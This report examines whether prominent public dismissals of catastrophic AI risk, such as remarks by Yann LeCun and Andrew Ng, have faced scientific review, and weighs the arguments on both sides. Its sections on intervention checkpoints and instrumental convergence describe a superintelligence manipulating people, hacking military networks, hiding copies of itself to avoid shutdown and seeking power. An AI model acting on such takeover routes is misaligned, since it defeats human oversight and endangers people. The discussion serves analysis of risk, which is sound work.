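# Whether dismissals of catastrophic AI risk have faced scientific review

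## What scientific review is and why it is thought to earn trust

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the part that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most scenarios involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual work at human level, or superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than people in nearly every intellectual field. Machine learning researchers disagree sharply about whether these risks deserve attention. Much of that disagreement takes place in interviews, opinion pieces, talks and social media posts, which don't have to pass scientific review.

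Yann LeCun won a Turing Award in 2018 for his work on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. That research went through the usual review, in which other specialists look for mistakes before publication. His best-known remarks about the future of humanity reached the public through the press instead. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), an article in *Fortune*, quoted him calling an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". A year later, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that such a threat was "complete B.S."

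Accounts differ on what the newspaper asked LeCun. The technology site TechSpot reported the question as whether AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity, while the games magazine PC Gamer reported it as whether humans should be afraid of the future of AI. The first question calls for a forecast about machines, while the second is closer to a request for advice on how to feel. A journal reviewer would have wanted to know which question LeCun was answering and what evidence he had for his answer.

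In this report, a dismissal is a confident public statement that catastrophic AI risk is negligible, impossible or not worth attention. A researcher who withholds judgement on the risk until there is better evidence has not dismissed it. When an expert dismisses the risk in an interview, the audience can't tell from that whether anyone qualified has examined the expert's reasons and tried to find flaws in them. The expert may still be right, and people who predict catastrophe also give many interviews.

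### What reviewers check, and who can say no

Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by independent specialists before a journal or conference accepts it. *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* (Lee and Schunn, 2011) divides the process into five decisions. The author chooses where to submit. An editor either rejects the manuscript at once (a "desk rejection") or sends it out for review, and then chooses the reviewers. The reviewers comment and recommend acceptance, rejection or revision, but the editor makes the final decision.

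Peer review varies in rigor more than the label suggests. Some of the reviewed argument about superintelligence appears in philosophy, and Lee and Schunn surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals, of whom 17 replied. Of these, 93% reject some manuscripts without outside review, at an average rate of 22%. About 63% sometimes decide on the basis of a single review, and only half consider choosing a reviewer whose views oppose the author's. So a "peer-reviewed" philosophy paper may have had only one outside reader, who may already have agreed with it.

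Machine learning relies more on conferences, which work to a deadline and spread the decision over more people. At the 2007 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, whose reviews Lee and Schunn also analysed, "action editors" chose the reviewers and wrote a summary with a recommendation, and the conference chair made the final decision. The meeting rejected about 41% of philosophy submissions and 20% of psychology submissions. The philosophy reviews listed as many good points as the psychology reviews but were about twice as likely to contain inflammatory criticism. Some of the difference in rejection rates may therefore come from how reviewers in each discipline tend to criticise, though the papers could also have differed in quality.

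Public claims about AI also appear in other forms, some of which look scholarly even though outside reviewers have not checked them. The table shows what review, if any, each form usually gets, though individual outlets differ.

| Form | Who checks it | What they check | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | An editor and one or more outside specialists | Evidence, methods, reasoning, originality, importance | The editor, on the reviewers' advice |
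| Conference paper | Several reviewers and a senior member who weighs their reports | Much the same, usually in one round | The conference chairs |
| Preprint (a paper posted publicly before, or without, peer review) | Moderators of the website | Whether it is a scholarly text on a suitable subject | The moderators, though seldom for being wrong |
| Edited magazine essay | An editor, sometimes a fact-checker | Interest, clarity, names, dates, quotations | The editor |
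| Journal editorial | The journal's own editors | Relevance and tone, sometimes facts | The editors, who have often written it |
| Institute report | Colleagues, and any outsiders whom the institute invites | Whatever the institute asks them to check | The institute itself |

Among publications that skip journal peer review, editorials are the easiest to mistake for reviewed research, because they carry the journal's name, a volume and a page number. A reader who finds one in a reference list has to open it to learn that no outside specialist assessed it. Many preprints are early versions of papers that later pass review, so work cited as a preprint may have been reviewed since. An institute's report may be read more critically than many journal articles, but the institute chooses the readers and can publish over their objections. A careful newspaper checks that an interview quotes the speaker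 accurately, but usually nobody there is responsible for checking whether the speaker's claims are true.

### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher of science Helen Longino set out an influential account of why criticism of this kind should make people more confident in a result in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), and developed it in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She starts from a gap between data and theory, which scientists fill with background assumptions. For example, fossils of the same land animals turn up on both sides of the Atlantic. A geologist who assumes that continents stay put will see them as evidence of a land bridge that has since sunk, while one who doesn't will see them as evidence that the continents were once joined. People often hold such assumptions without noticing, so even an honest scientist has no reliable way to catch them alone, but others who assume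 something different can catch them.

Longino's 1996 chapter *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* lists four features that a community needs for its agreement to count as knowledge. The dispute over continental drift illustrates all four. *Scientific Disagreements* (Šešelja, 2026) uses that dispute as a case of scientific controversy gone wrong.

She asks first for publicly recognised venues, usually journals and conferences, in which people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, the main problem raised in the debate that followed was what could push a continent. When an objection like this is made publicly, the theory's supporters know what they have to find.

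Longino requires uptake of criticism, meaning that a community's beliefs change over time in response to it, because a community could otherwise hear its critics politely and carry on as before. For a single claim, uptake means a visible revision or a reasoned defence. Supporters of continental drift did rather well by this measure. Alexander du Toit added evidence in the early 1920s, and by the end of the decade Arthur Holmes had proposed solutions to the problem of what mechanism moved the continents. Meanwhile, a number of North American earth scientists continued to treat the theory as futile, and some ridiculed it. Research on it largely stopped for some thirty years, until the theory returned in the 1960s as plate tectonics.

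The demand for a mechanism was at least fair, because Holmes could see what would meet it. Longino requires shared public standards for this reason. Under such standards, members of the community must attend to criticism that bears on their aims, but they need not answer every complaint. The standards are themselves open to criticism. Nothing du Toit or Holmes could have produced would have answered ridicule, because it set no standard for them to meet.

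Equality of intellectual authority is the most disputed of the four conditions. It requires that agreement not come from political or economic power or from shutting out dissenters, whose views may expose a shared mistake. Supporters of drift who had answered the main objection were owed a reply, regardless of who they were or where they worked. Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, reports that the philosopher Alvin Goldman thought the condition mistaken because not everyone deserves equal respect on scientific questions. Wray considers this a misreading, and Longino's own wording supports him. The condition imposes duties of inclusion but does not give everyone the same authority regardless of training or record. Longino now calls it "tempered" equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) explains the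 term to mean that any perspective starts with some claim to a hearing but can lose equal standing by failing to engage with or respond to criticism. This presumably applies to prizewinners as well as outsiders.

The point about economic power applies to companies on both sides of the debate over AI risk. PC Gamer's headline described LeCun's answer as the attitude to expect from a company with so much "skin in the AI game", and companies that warn about AI also have products to sell. Commercial interest may have shaped LeCun's answer, but that wouldn't show the answer is wrong. Where the conditions hold, readers have less need to guess at motives, because critics with other interests have already examined the argument.

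Many ridiculed theories deserved ridicule, so the drift story supports only a limited conclusion. Šešelja's own claim, which goes back to work with Erik Weber in 2012, is only that the arguments available at the time made drift worth pursuing. Geologists of the 1920s did not have to believe the theory, but they should not have dropped it without a proper answer.

Members of a community who all share an assumption will not expose it by reviewing one another, and their agreement may even entrench it. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, therefore wants criticism from outside the community as well as from within. For example, if most machine learning researchers held the same view of how a very capable system would behave, they might need philosophers or economists to point out that they were assuming it. Longino also says that when critics show an assumption lacks firm support,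 those who hold it need not abandon it unless it conflicts with accepted data or with the community's other commitments. But they do have to acknowledge that it could be otherwise and give up excessive confidence. Dismissals of catastrophic AI risk are confident by definition, and that confidence is what such criticism threatens most.

Philip Kitcher holds that a belief must be true to count as knowledge, and he fears that Longino's theory of knowledge leads to relativism by reducing truth to whatever a community accepts. Wray replies that it does not, and that Longino separates knowledge from opinion by asking how people ought to reach agreement. The disagreement matters less here because Kitcher too wants to understand which social conditions help individuals form well-grounded beliefs, and the four conditions can serve as a way of catching errors even if they do not define knowledge.

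### What review does not guarantee

Passing review does not guarantee that a claim is true. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, which took twelve years to debunk, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Scientists repeat one another's experiments less often than outsiders imagine, and results continue to circulate after later work has contradicted them. Reviewers can also be inconsistent or snobbish. Lee and Schunn describe an experiment in which psychologists resubmitted published articles to the same prestigious journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90%, citing "serious methodological flaws". Those journals normally rejected 80% of submissions, so the result may owe as much to inconsistency as to prejudice.

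Good criticism also happens outside journals, and in machine learning it often has to. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the field's conferences, describes a researcher who found an error in published work and announced it on Twitter. He never wrote it up because he thought the research community would not value such a publication. His correction therefore lacks the peer-reviewed standing that the flawed paper still has. A search confined to journals would miss it, so a fair check of any claim about AI has to cover other sources too.

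### How to check a dismissal

1. Restate the dismissal as one or more claims definite enough for a reviewer to test. "Complete B.S." will not do as it stands.
2. Trace the statement to the place where the speaker first made it, and find out who, if anyone, could have refused to publish it.
3. Search the reviewed literature for the same claim, whoever made it. LeCun need not have written the paper himself. The search may be short, because academic criticism of existential risk is scarce.
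4. Read the reviewed arguments that come closest, together with the replies to them, and look for uptake on both sides.
5. Compare what a reviewed paper established with what people say in public on the strength of it.
6. Look beyond journals, to forecasting tournaments, structured debates between people who disagree, and official assessments.
7. Decide what any remaining gap shows, keeping in mind the view that those who predict catastrophe carry the burden of proof.

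## Turning a dismissal into claims that reviewers can test

LeCun has called the threat "complete B.S.", but he has also given reasons, some of them specific enough to dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI. In one strand of his argument, LeCun says roughly that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will block the manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also says that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will keep a decisive lead, and that countermeasures have followed new technologies throughout history. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

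A journal editor could find reviewers for all of this. Computer security researchers know how well filters hold up against attackers who adapt to them, and economists study how fast inventions spread between firms. A historian might object that the record of countermeasures comes entirely from dangers that humanity survived, so it may not apply to a danger that would leave nobody to learn from it. Koçak and colleagues find that much the same point divides LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from its worst failures.

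### Four kinds of claim

Knowing what kind of claim the speaker is making helps in choosing reviewers. An empirical claim is about how things are or what causes what, and present evidence can count against it. A conceptual claim is about what an idea means or whether it makes sense, so reviewers test it with arguments and counterexamples. Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives, but reviewers can examine the reasoning behind it and the forecaster's past record. A policy claim is about what people should do. Because it mixes facts with values, reviewers can settle only the factual part.

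The usual dismissals sort like this, with some overlap:

| Dismissal | Kind of claim | Who could review it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is impossible | Conceptual if the idea supposedly makes no sense, empirical if some barrier supposedly blocks it | Philosophers of mind, computer scientists, neuroscientists | A coherent definition that a machine could meet, or a system that gets past the barrier |
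| Superhuman AI is far off | Forecast | Machine learning researchers who measure progress, forecasting specialists | Faster progress than the speaker's date allows |
| It would have no wish to dominate | Conceptual and empirical | Decision theorists, researchers who test how AI systems behave | A sound argument that most goals favour taking control, or systems that seek power without instruction |
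| Engineers will make it safe | Forecast | Safety engineers, computer security specialists | Dangerous faults that persist after developers try to fix them |
| People would step in | Forecast | Political scientists, historians of technology, security specialists | Cases in which people saw a comparable danger and failed to act |
| The worry distracts from present harms | Empirical and policy | Social scientists, policy analysts | Money and lawmaking for present harms that hold up as the worry spreads |

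Koçak and colleagues use a finer scheme that separates current facts, causes, forecasts, definitions and values. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on another disagreement. Where two arguments conflicted, roughly 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. If these figures are right, research could narrow much of the dispute.

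The language models did both the extraction and the sorting. Two human reviewers checked only the extraction, and had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they examined. Podcast guests are also an unusual sample of experts. Still, one finding is useful to anyone restating a dismissal: for 76% of conclusions, the supporting argument had at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Anyone restating such an argument has to guess the missing premise, and a hostile guess produces an argument that the speaker could fairly disown.

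The claim that AI would have no wish to dominate shows how much can depend on exact wording. People who fear AI often appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that this leaves open how much power an agent would seek. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power does not always help him do it better. Svarc says a prediction of catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI does best by pursuing power even if that destroys humanity. People who dismiss the risk have a similar problem, because refuting the stronger claim does not by itself show that a powerful AI would leave people alone.

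### "Not soon" and "never"

The claims that superhuman AI is impossible and that it is far off are often made together, but they need different evidence, because a claim of impossibility has to hold at every future date. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists a scientific barrier among four ways humanity might survive AI. The paper discusses doubts about whether intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of than a person, and mentions a reply from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a being that has the same thoughts as a human but computes a trillion times faster. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that AI of roughly human ability could threaten humanity, so even a proof that superintelligence is incoherent would not remove all the risk.

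The claim that catastrophic AI risk is "far off" is a forecast, and someone can believe it while taking the risk seriously. In the forum post *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher calls the risk "absolutely real" but distant enough that work on both capabilities and safety should continue. The researcher also finds it "rather silly" to think that sufficiently powerful AI could never pose such a risk. Citing this researcher as evidence that the risk is negligible would be a mistake.

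The opposite mistake is to treat a long-range estimate as a refutation of a short-range one. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, so they do not contradict someone who expects no catastrophe in the next twenty years. Even a steady risk of 0.1% per decade adds up to about 1% over a century and just under 10% over a thousand years. A dismissal that doesn't specify a period is therefore hard to review, and the first thing to ask the speaker is what period they mean.

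### How unlikely each step has to be

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that catastrophe requires four conditions:

1. AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity.
2. People fail to ban such systems.
3. The systems have goals that lead them to cause a catastrophe.
4. People fail to detect and disable them in time.

These are the failures of the four safeguards that Cappelen and colleagues describe. They compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because an accident gets through only where the holes line up. The probability of catastrophe is then

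P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where p₁ is the probability of the first condition and each later p is the probability of its condition given that the earlier ones have come about. Someone who has no idea about any of the steps might put each at 50%. The result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Being unsure about everything does not make the risk negligible.

To get the total below 0.1% with equal steps, each p must be below the fourth root of 0.001, about 18%. The speaker must therefore be at least 82% confident that each safeguard would hold even if all the earlier ones had failed. A speaker who relies only on the claim that AI would have no wish to dominate, and has no view on the other three conditions, must be more than 99% sure of that claim, because with the other three at 50%, the remaining p has to be below 0.8%.

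It is easy to forget that each condition's probability should be estimated given that the earlier ones have come about. Suppose that each of four conditions looks 18% likely on its own, but that once the first comes about, each of the others becomes 90% likely, because a system that powerful is also hard to ban, control and detect. The probability of all four is then about 13%, instead of the 0.1% found by multiplying the standalone figures. Anyone can also reach a tiny number by splitting the story into enough steps. Ten conditions at 50% each give just under 0.1%, so a reviewer should ask whether catastrophe needs all ten and whether the later ones are still only 50% likely once the earlier ones are in place.

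The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of four safeguards omits other ways humanity could survive. For instance, if there were many superhuman AIs, the well-behaved ones might restrain the rest, which is close to what LeCun expects from AI assistants. The method would then give an upper bound on the risk rather than an estimate of it. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are willing to add this scenario as a fifth safeguard, but they doubt that omitting it makes their estimates much too high. If this safeguard also had a 50% chance of failing, the illustrative figure would fall from 6.25% to about 3%.

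Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that the approach reverses the usual order by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. A sceptic may see no reason to start there, and the arithmetic doesn't require anyone to accept 50% at any step. It only shows that a sceptic who calls the risk "negligible" must assign a very low probability to at least one condition or fairly low probabilities to all of them.

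Even a 0.1% risk may be too high to ignore. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance that everyone dies amounts to eight million expected deaths. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate in commercial aviation, which is about one serious accident per 10 million flights. To meet that bound, each of the four conditions would need a probability below about 1.8%. This number should not carry much weight, because a risk per flight is not really comparable to a risk over centuries. One could also object that Price's principle would require people to take seriously any story with enough deaths in it. Price calls this a reasonable point but says it does not apply here, because the probabilities that people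 claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

### Human frailty and the chance to intervene

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, restates three arguments that circulate mainly in the media. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Swoboda and colleagues say that they are not attributing premises or conclusions to particular people and that they care less about matching anyone's exact position. Refuting one of their restatements therefore does not necessarily refute the views of Steven Pinker or Melanie Mitchell, whose remarks they use as examples. They also use "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which is narrower than catastrophic AI risk.

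What they call the Argument from Human Frailty begins with the limits of human knowledge, judgement and character. In short:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as careless design, reckless use or weak regulation.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reason to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios about AGI, superintelligence or AI takeover.

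Swoboda and colleagues doubt that frailty lies behind every case, because separate groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce results that become dangerous when others combine them. A defender can answer that combining results without checking the danger is itself a frailty. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the premise becomes trivial if every technological harm counts as frailty. The defender's best response is to define the term more narrowly. "Frailty" could mean lapses that an auditor or regulator could identify in advance, as aviation inspectors do. The premise would then be informative, but it would no longer obviously cover every route to catastrophe.

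Their objection to the conclusion is harder to answer. To learn which frailties matter most, someone may have to study the scenarios that the argument excludes. A defender could argue that, because budgets are limited, work against carelessness should come first, since it is useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. This is a sensible argument about priorities, but it needs figures for what each kind of work costs and achieves. It also supports spending less on takeover scenarios, not ignoring them.

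The authors also suspect that people may be too frail to manage the problem at all. They point out that LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who warns about AI, assess the risk so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. A defender can use the same frailty to argue that people who can't manage ordinary carelessness are unlikely to design good safeguards for machines that don't exist yet. The authors add that humanity probably gets only one chance with superintelligence. To answer this, the defender needs LeCun's forecast that AI will improve gradually, giving people practice with weaker systems.

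The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which Pinker shortens to "don't build one", is simpler. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people failed to intervene at each of several points. They would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.

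Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly worthless. A superintelligence by definition far outperforms people, so they expect it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. Someone defending the dismissal should question whether those abilities follow from the definition. Excellent planning does not by itself provide electricity, computer chips or somewhere to run undetected, and Swoboda and colleagues give no estimate of how likely any of these moves is to succeed. But this reply holds only if the machine stays dependent on people, and they might give up control gradually, for ordinary commercial reasons, without noticing a checkpoint.

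The authors see more promise in the decision whether to build the system, but it would work only if people recognised the danger in time and cooperated to stop everyone from going ahead. New AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and companies have financial reasons to play down risks. The authors argue that cooperation is hard because no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Uuk's affiliation is relevant here because the authors are using his own institute's letter as evidence. A defender can fairly say that refusing a voluntary pause before any disaster is weak evidence of what companies would do after one, or under a legal ban. Lawmakers also don't need to know exactly where the danger begins if they set limits well short of it.

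The larger weakness is in the conclusion, because the argument shows at most that people *could* prevent a catastrophe, while dismissing the risk requires showing that they *would*. Price describes a case in which people could have prevented a disaster but did not. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the Space Shuttle *Challenger*'s booster seals warned that it was too cold to launch. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. The launch decision was a checkpoint with clear warnings, obvious experts and institutions whose job was to listen. One failure does not show that people usually fail, but anyone who relies on checkpoints should estimate how often they work.

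### Whether the worry distracts from present harms

The Distraction Argument is different because it could be sound even if the risk were high. Its defenders say that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. To conclude that catastrophic risk isn't worth attention, they would also have to claim that the risk is small or that present harms matter more.

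Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of catastrophic AI risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on AI that does not exist yet. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

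The authors mostly dispute the causal claims. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. A defender of the causal claims can accept that ChatGPT was the main cause and still hold that talk of an all-powerful technology added to the excitement. Executives may also have been powerful already and used existential risk to keep the discussion on topics that suited them. The veto is also ambiguous, because legislators had spent time on the bill before the governor rejected it.

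The authors dispute the other premise by arguing that attention is not a fixed quantity. They cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. A defender can reasonably reply that a grant committee's budget and a legislature's calendar are fixed in the short run. The authors concede that there could be some distraction and some trade-offs, and they reject only the stronger claim. The defender therefore needs data on how much distraction there is.

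For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in all and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later rounds, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

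The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. The result closest to supporting the distraction claim came in May, when existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple hypotheses, this effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger June experiment did not replicate it.

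This is good evidence against one version of the claim, that reading alarming headlines makes members of the public care less about present harms. It doesn't show what years of such coverage do. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a funder with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The experiments didn't measure how funders spend money or how lawmakers use their time, which is often what critics have in mind. The editors of *Nature*, for example, complained that the doomsday narrative encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

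Hoes was careful about this in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The published article's title is worded less carefully, and the online commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the result comes from testing a weaker claim than the one critics made. To test the critics' claim, researchers could compare grants, hearings and bills on bias or misinformation in places where existential risk became a prominent topic with those in places where it did not.

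## Tracing where prominent dismissals were made

People often repeat a dismissal in a shorter or stronger form than the original, and anyone who starts from the repeated version may search for the wrong reviewed paper. Tracing a statement takes four steps.

1. Find the original wording. This means the recording, the transcript or the first article to print the words, along with the date and the question that the speaker was answering.
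2. Find the speaker's fullest statement of the same claim. A remark at a press event may compress an argument that the speaker has set out at length elsewhere.
3. Identify what kind of item the fullest statement is. Journals usually label editorials, columns and interviews, and many print the dates on which they received and accepted a research article.
4. Search the speaker's publication list for a reviewed version. Personal websites, Google Scholar and DBLP (an index of computer science papers) each miss some items, so use more than one and write down the search terms and the date.

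### Andrew Ng and the population of Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. People remember him for saying that worrying about killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he said this at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. But the comparison is at least a year older. A longer version appears in an undated interview now on the website Splinter, *The case against killer robots*. Robohub's repost, *The case against killer robots* (2015), credits the interview to the news site Fusion and shows that it was out by 27 February 2015.

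In the interview, Ng says he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He says people may one day colonise Mars and die of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He allows that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. When the reporter asks whether he expects sentient AI within 40 years, Ng replies that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and the reporter notes that this doesn't answer the question.

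So Ng was making a forecast and drawing a conclusion about priorities. An article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017) states that AI will not someday control the human race, but that sentence is the writer's. The article quotes Ng as seeing "no clear path" to sentient AI and then making the Mars comparison. Attributing the writer's sentence to Ng changes his claim from "not soon" to "never".

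A referee for the original claim might first question the analogy. Overpopulation on Mars would build up slowly and visibly, so people could safely leave it for later, but people disagree about whether dangerous AI would come with as much warning. The referee would also want evidence about timing. Ng pointed out that translation software had been trained on more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people. That was a reasonable argument that the algorithms of 2015 were not enough, but it is weak evidence about later systems.

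Ng's position has since shifted. In June 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he did not understand how AI could pose a risk of human extinction, and he asked who could explain it to him. This is more doubt than dismissal, and it no longer depends on the danger being centuries away.

### Yann LeCun from 2023 to 2026

LeCun used the words "preposterously ridiculous" at a press event in Paris in June 2023. According to Taylor, he argued that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines, that AI will run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years.

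His fullest public statement seems to be TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, from later that year. He argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to take over. In his view, the desire to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies, and orangutans, which he describes as smart but not social, lack it. He adds that designers can hard-wire an AI's objectives so that "by construction" it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails.

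LeCun compares AI to jet aircraft in both places, but he makes a different point each time. In Paris he said that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because turbojets did not exist yet. This explains why nobody can yet show how to make a superintelligence safe, but it doesn't show that anyone will. In *TIME* he said that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and filled it with a thousand people without testing it. This is a prediction that developers will test their systems properly before relying on them, which is a claim about how companies behave.

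The magazine's editors added a note saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. This careful edit corrected the history but did not address whether AI developers could safely rely on the same kind of trial and error.

LeCun's conclusion was the same in spring 2026. In an interview for Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and, in the reporter's paraphrase, wrong. His stated reason was that some high school students have become depressed after reading that AI will cause human extinction. If he is right about the students, the fear does harm, but that doesn't show that the prediction is false.

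*An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) retells the interview for *Fortune* but applies the same two quoted words to warnings about unemployment instead. Anyone who relied on that headline would think LeCun's latest statement on extinction was about jobs. Second-hand quotation causes many errors like this, which readers can avoid by checking the earlier article or, better, the transcript if one exists.

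LeCun has kept the same conclusion since changing employers. In 2023 he told *TIME* that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent". He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building systems meant to overcome the reasoning limits he sees in current models. He advised Axios readers to ignore the heads of AI companies, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". By the same standard, he has a vested interest too, because his company benefits if people believe its competitors' approach will not reach human-level AI.

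### The statements side by side

The table adds three statements by other researchers. "Open" in the last column means the question is unsettled. The entries come from following up the statements themselves, whereas writing "none found" would require a complete search of each person's publications.

| Person | Claim | Date | Venue | What the venue checks | Reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
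| Yann LeCun | An AI threat to humanity is "preposterously ridiculous" | June 2023 | Press event in Paris | Reporters check the quotation | Open; his 2022 position paper is the nearest technical text |
| Yann LeCun | Intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and designers can hard-wire safe objectives | 2023 | Interview in *TIME* | Editors check quotations and some facts | Open; the position paper covers only the objectives |
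| Yann LeCun | Extinction fears are wrong and "extremely destructive" | Spring 2026 | Interview with Axios | Editors check quotations | Open |
| Andrew Ng | Work on preventing evil AI is unproductive for now | February 2015 | Interview with Fusion | Editors check quotations | Open |
| Rodney Brooks | Many fears about AI rest on mistaken predictions of how it will develop | October 2017 | Essay in *MIT Technology Review* | Editors check interest, clarity and facts | Open; an earlier version was on his own website |
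| Blake Richards and three co-authors | Fear of extinction by AI is misplaced and distracts from present harms | July 2023 | Essay in *Noema* | Editors check interest, clarity and facts | Open |
| Melanie Mitchell | Doubts that AI is an existential threat | 2024 | Interview in *El País* | Editors check quotations and translation | Open; her column in *Science* is a separate piece on another subject |

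Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, probably makes the most developed argument of the three newcomers. His essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, lists common forecasting errors, such as assuming that a machine that does one task well is as broadly competent as a person who does. He also argues that superintelligence would not take people by surprise, because the world would change along with the technology. A referee could ask for evidence that institutions adapt as fast as AI improves. Since January 2018 Brooks has published dated predictions about robots and AI and scored them every year. He does the scoring himself, but few people who dismiss the risk have done as much to let readers check their judgement.

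The *Noema* essay has four authors, and each one's latest position has to be checked separately. Three months later, one of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, co-wrote a piece with Peter Norvig in the same magazine arguing that AGI is already here. The two views are compatible, but it would be wrong to cite him as someone who thinks the risk is small because AGI is far away.

*El País* publishes in Spanish and English, so a quotation from Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, may have been translated into Spanish and back. She argued alongside LeCun in a public debate in 2023 that AI does not pose an existential threat, but without her exact words from 2024, readers can't tell whether she was then dismissing the risk or doubting it.

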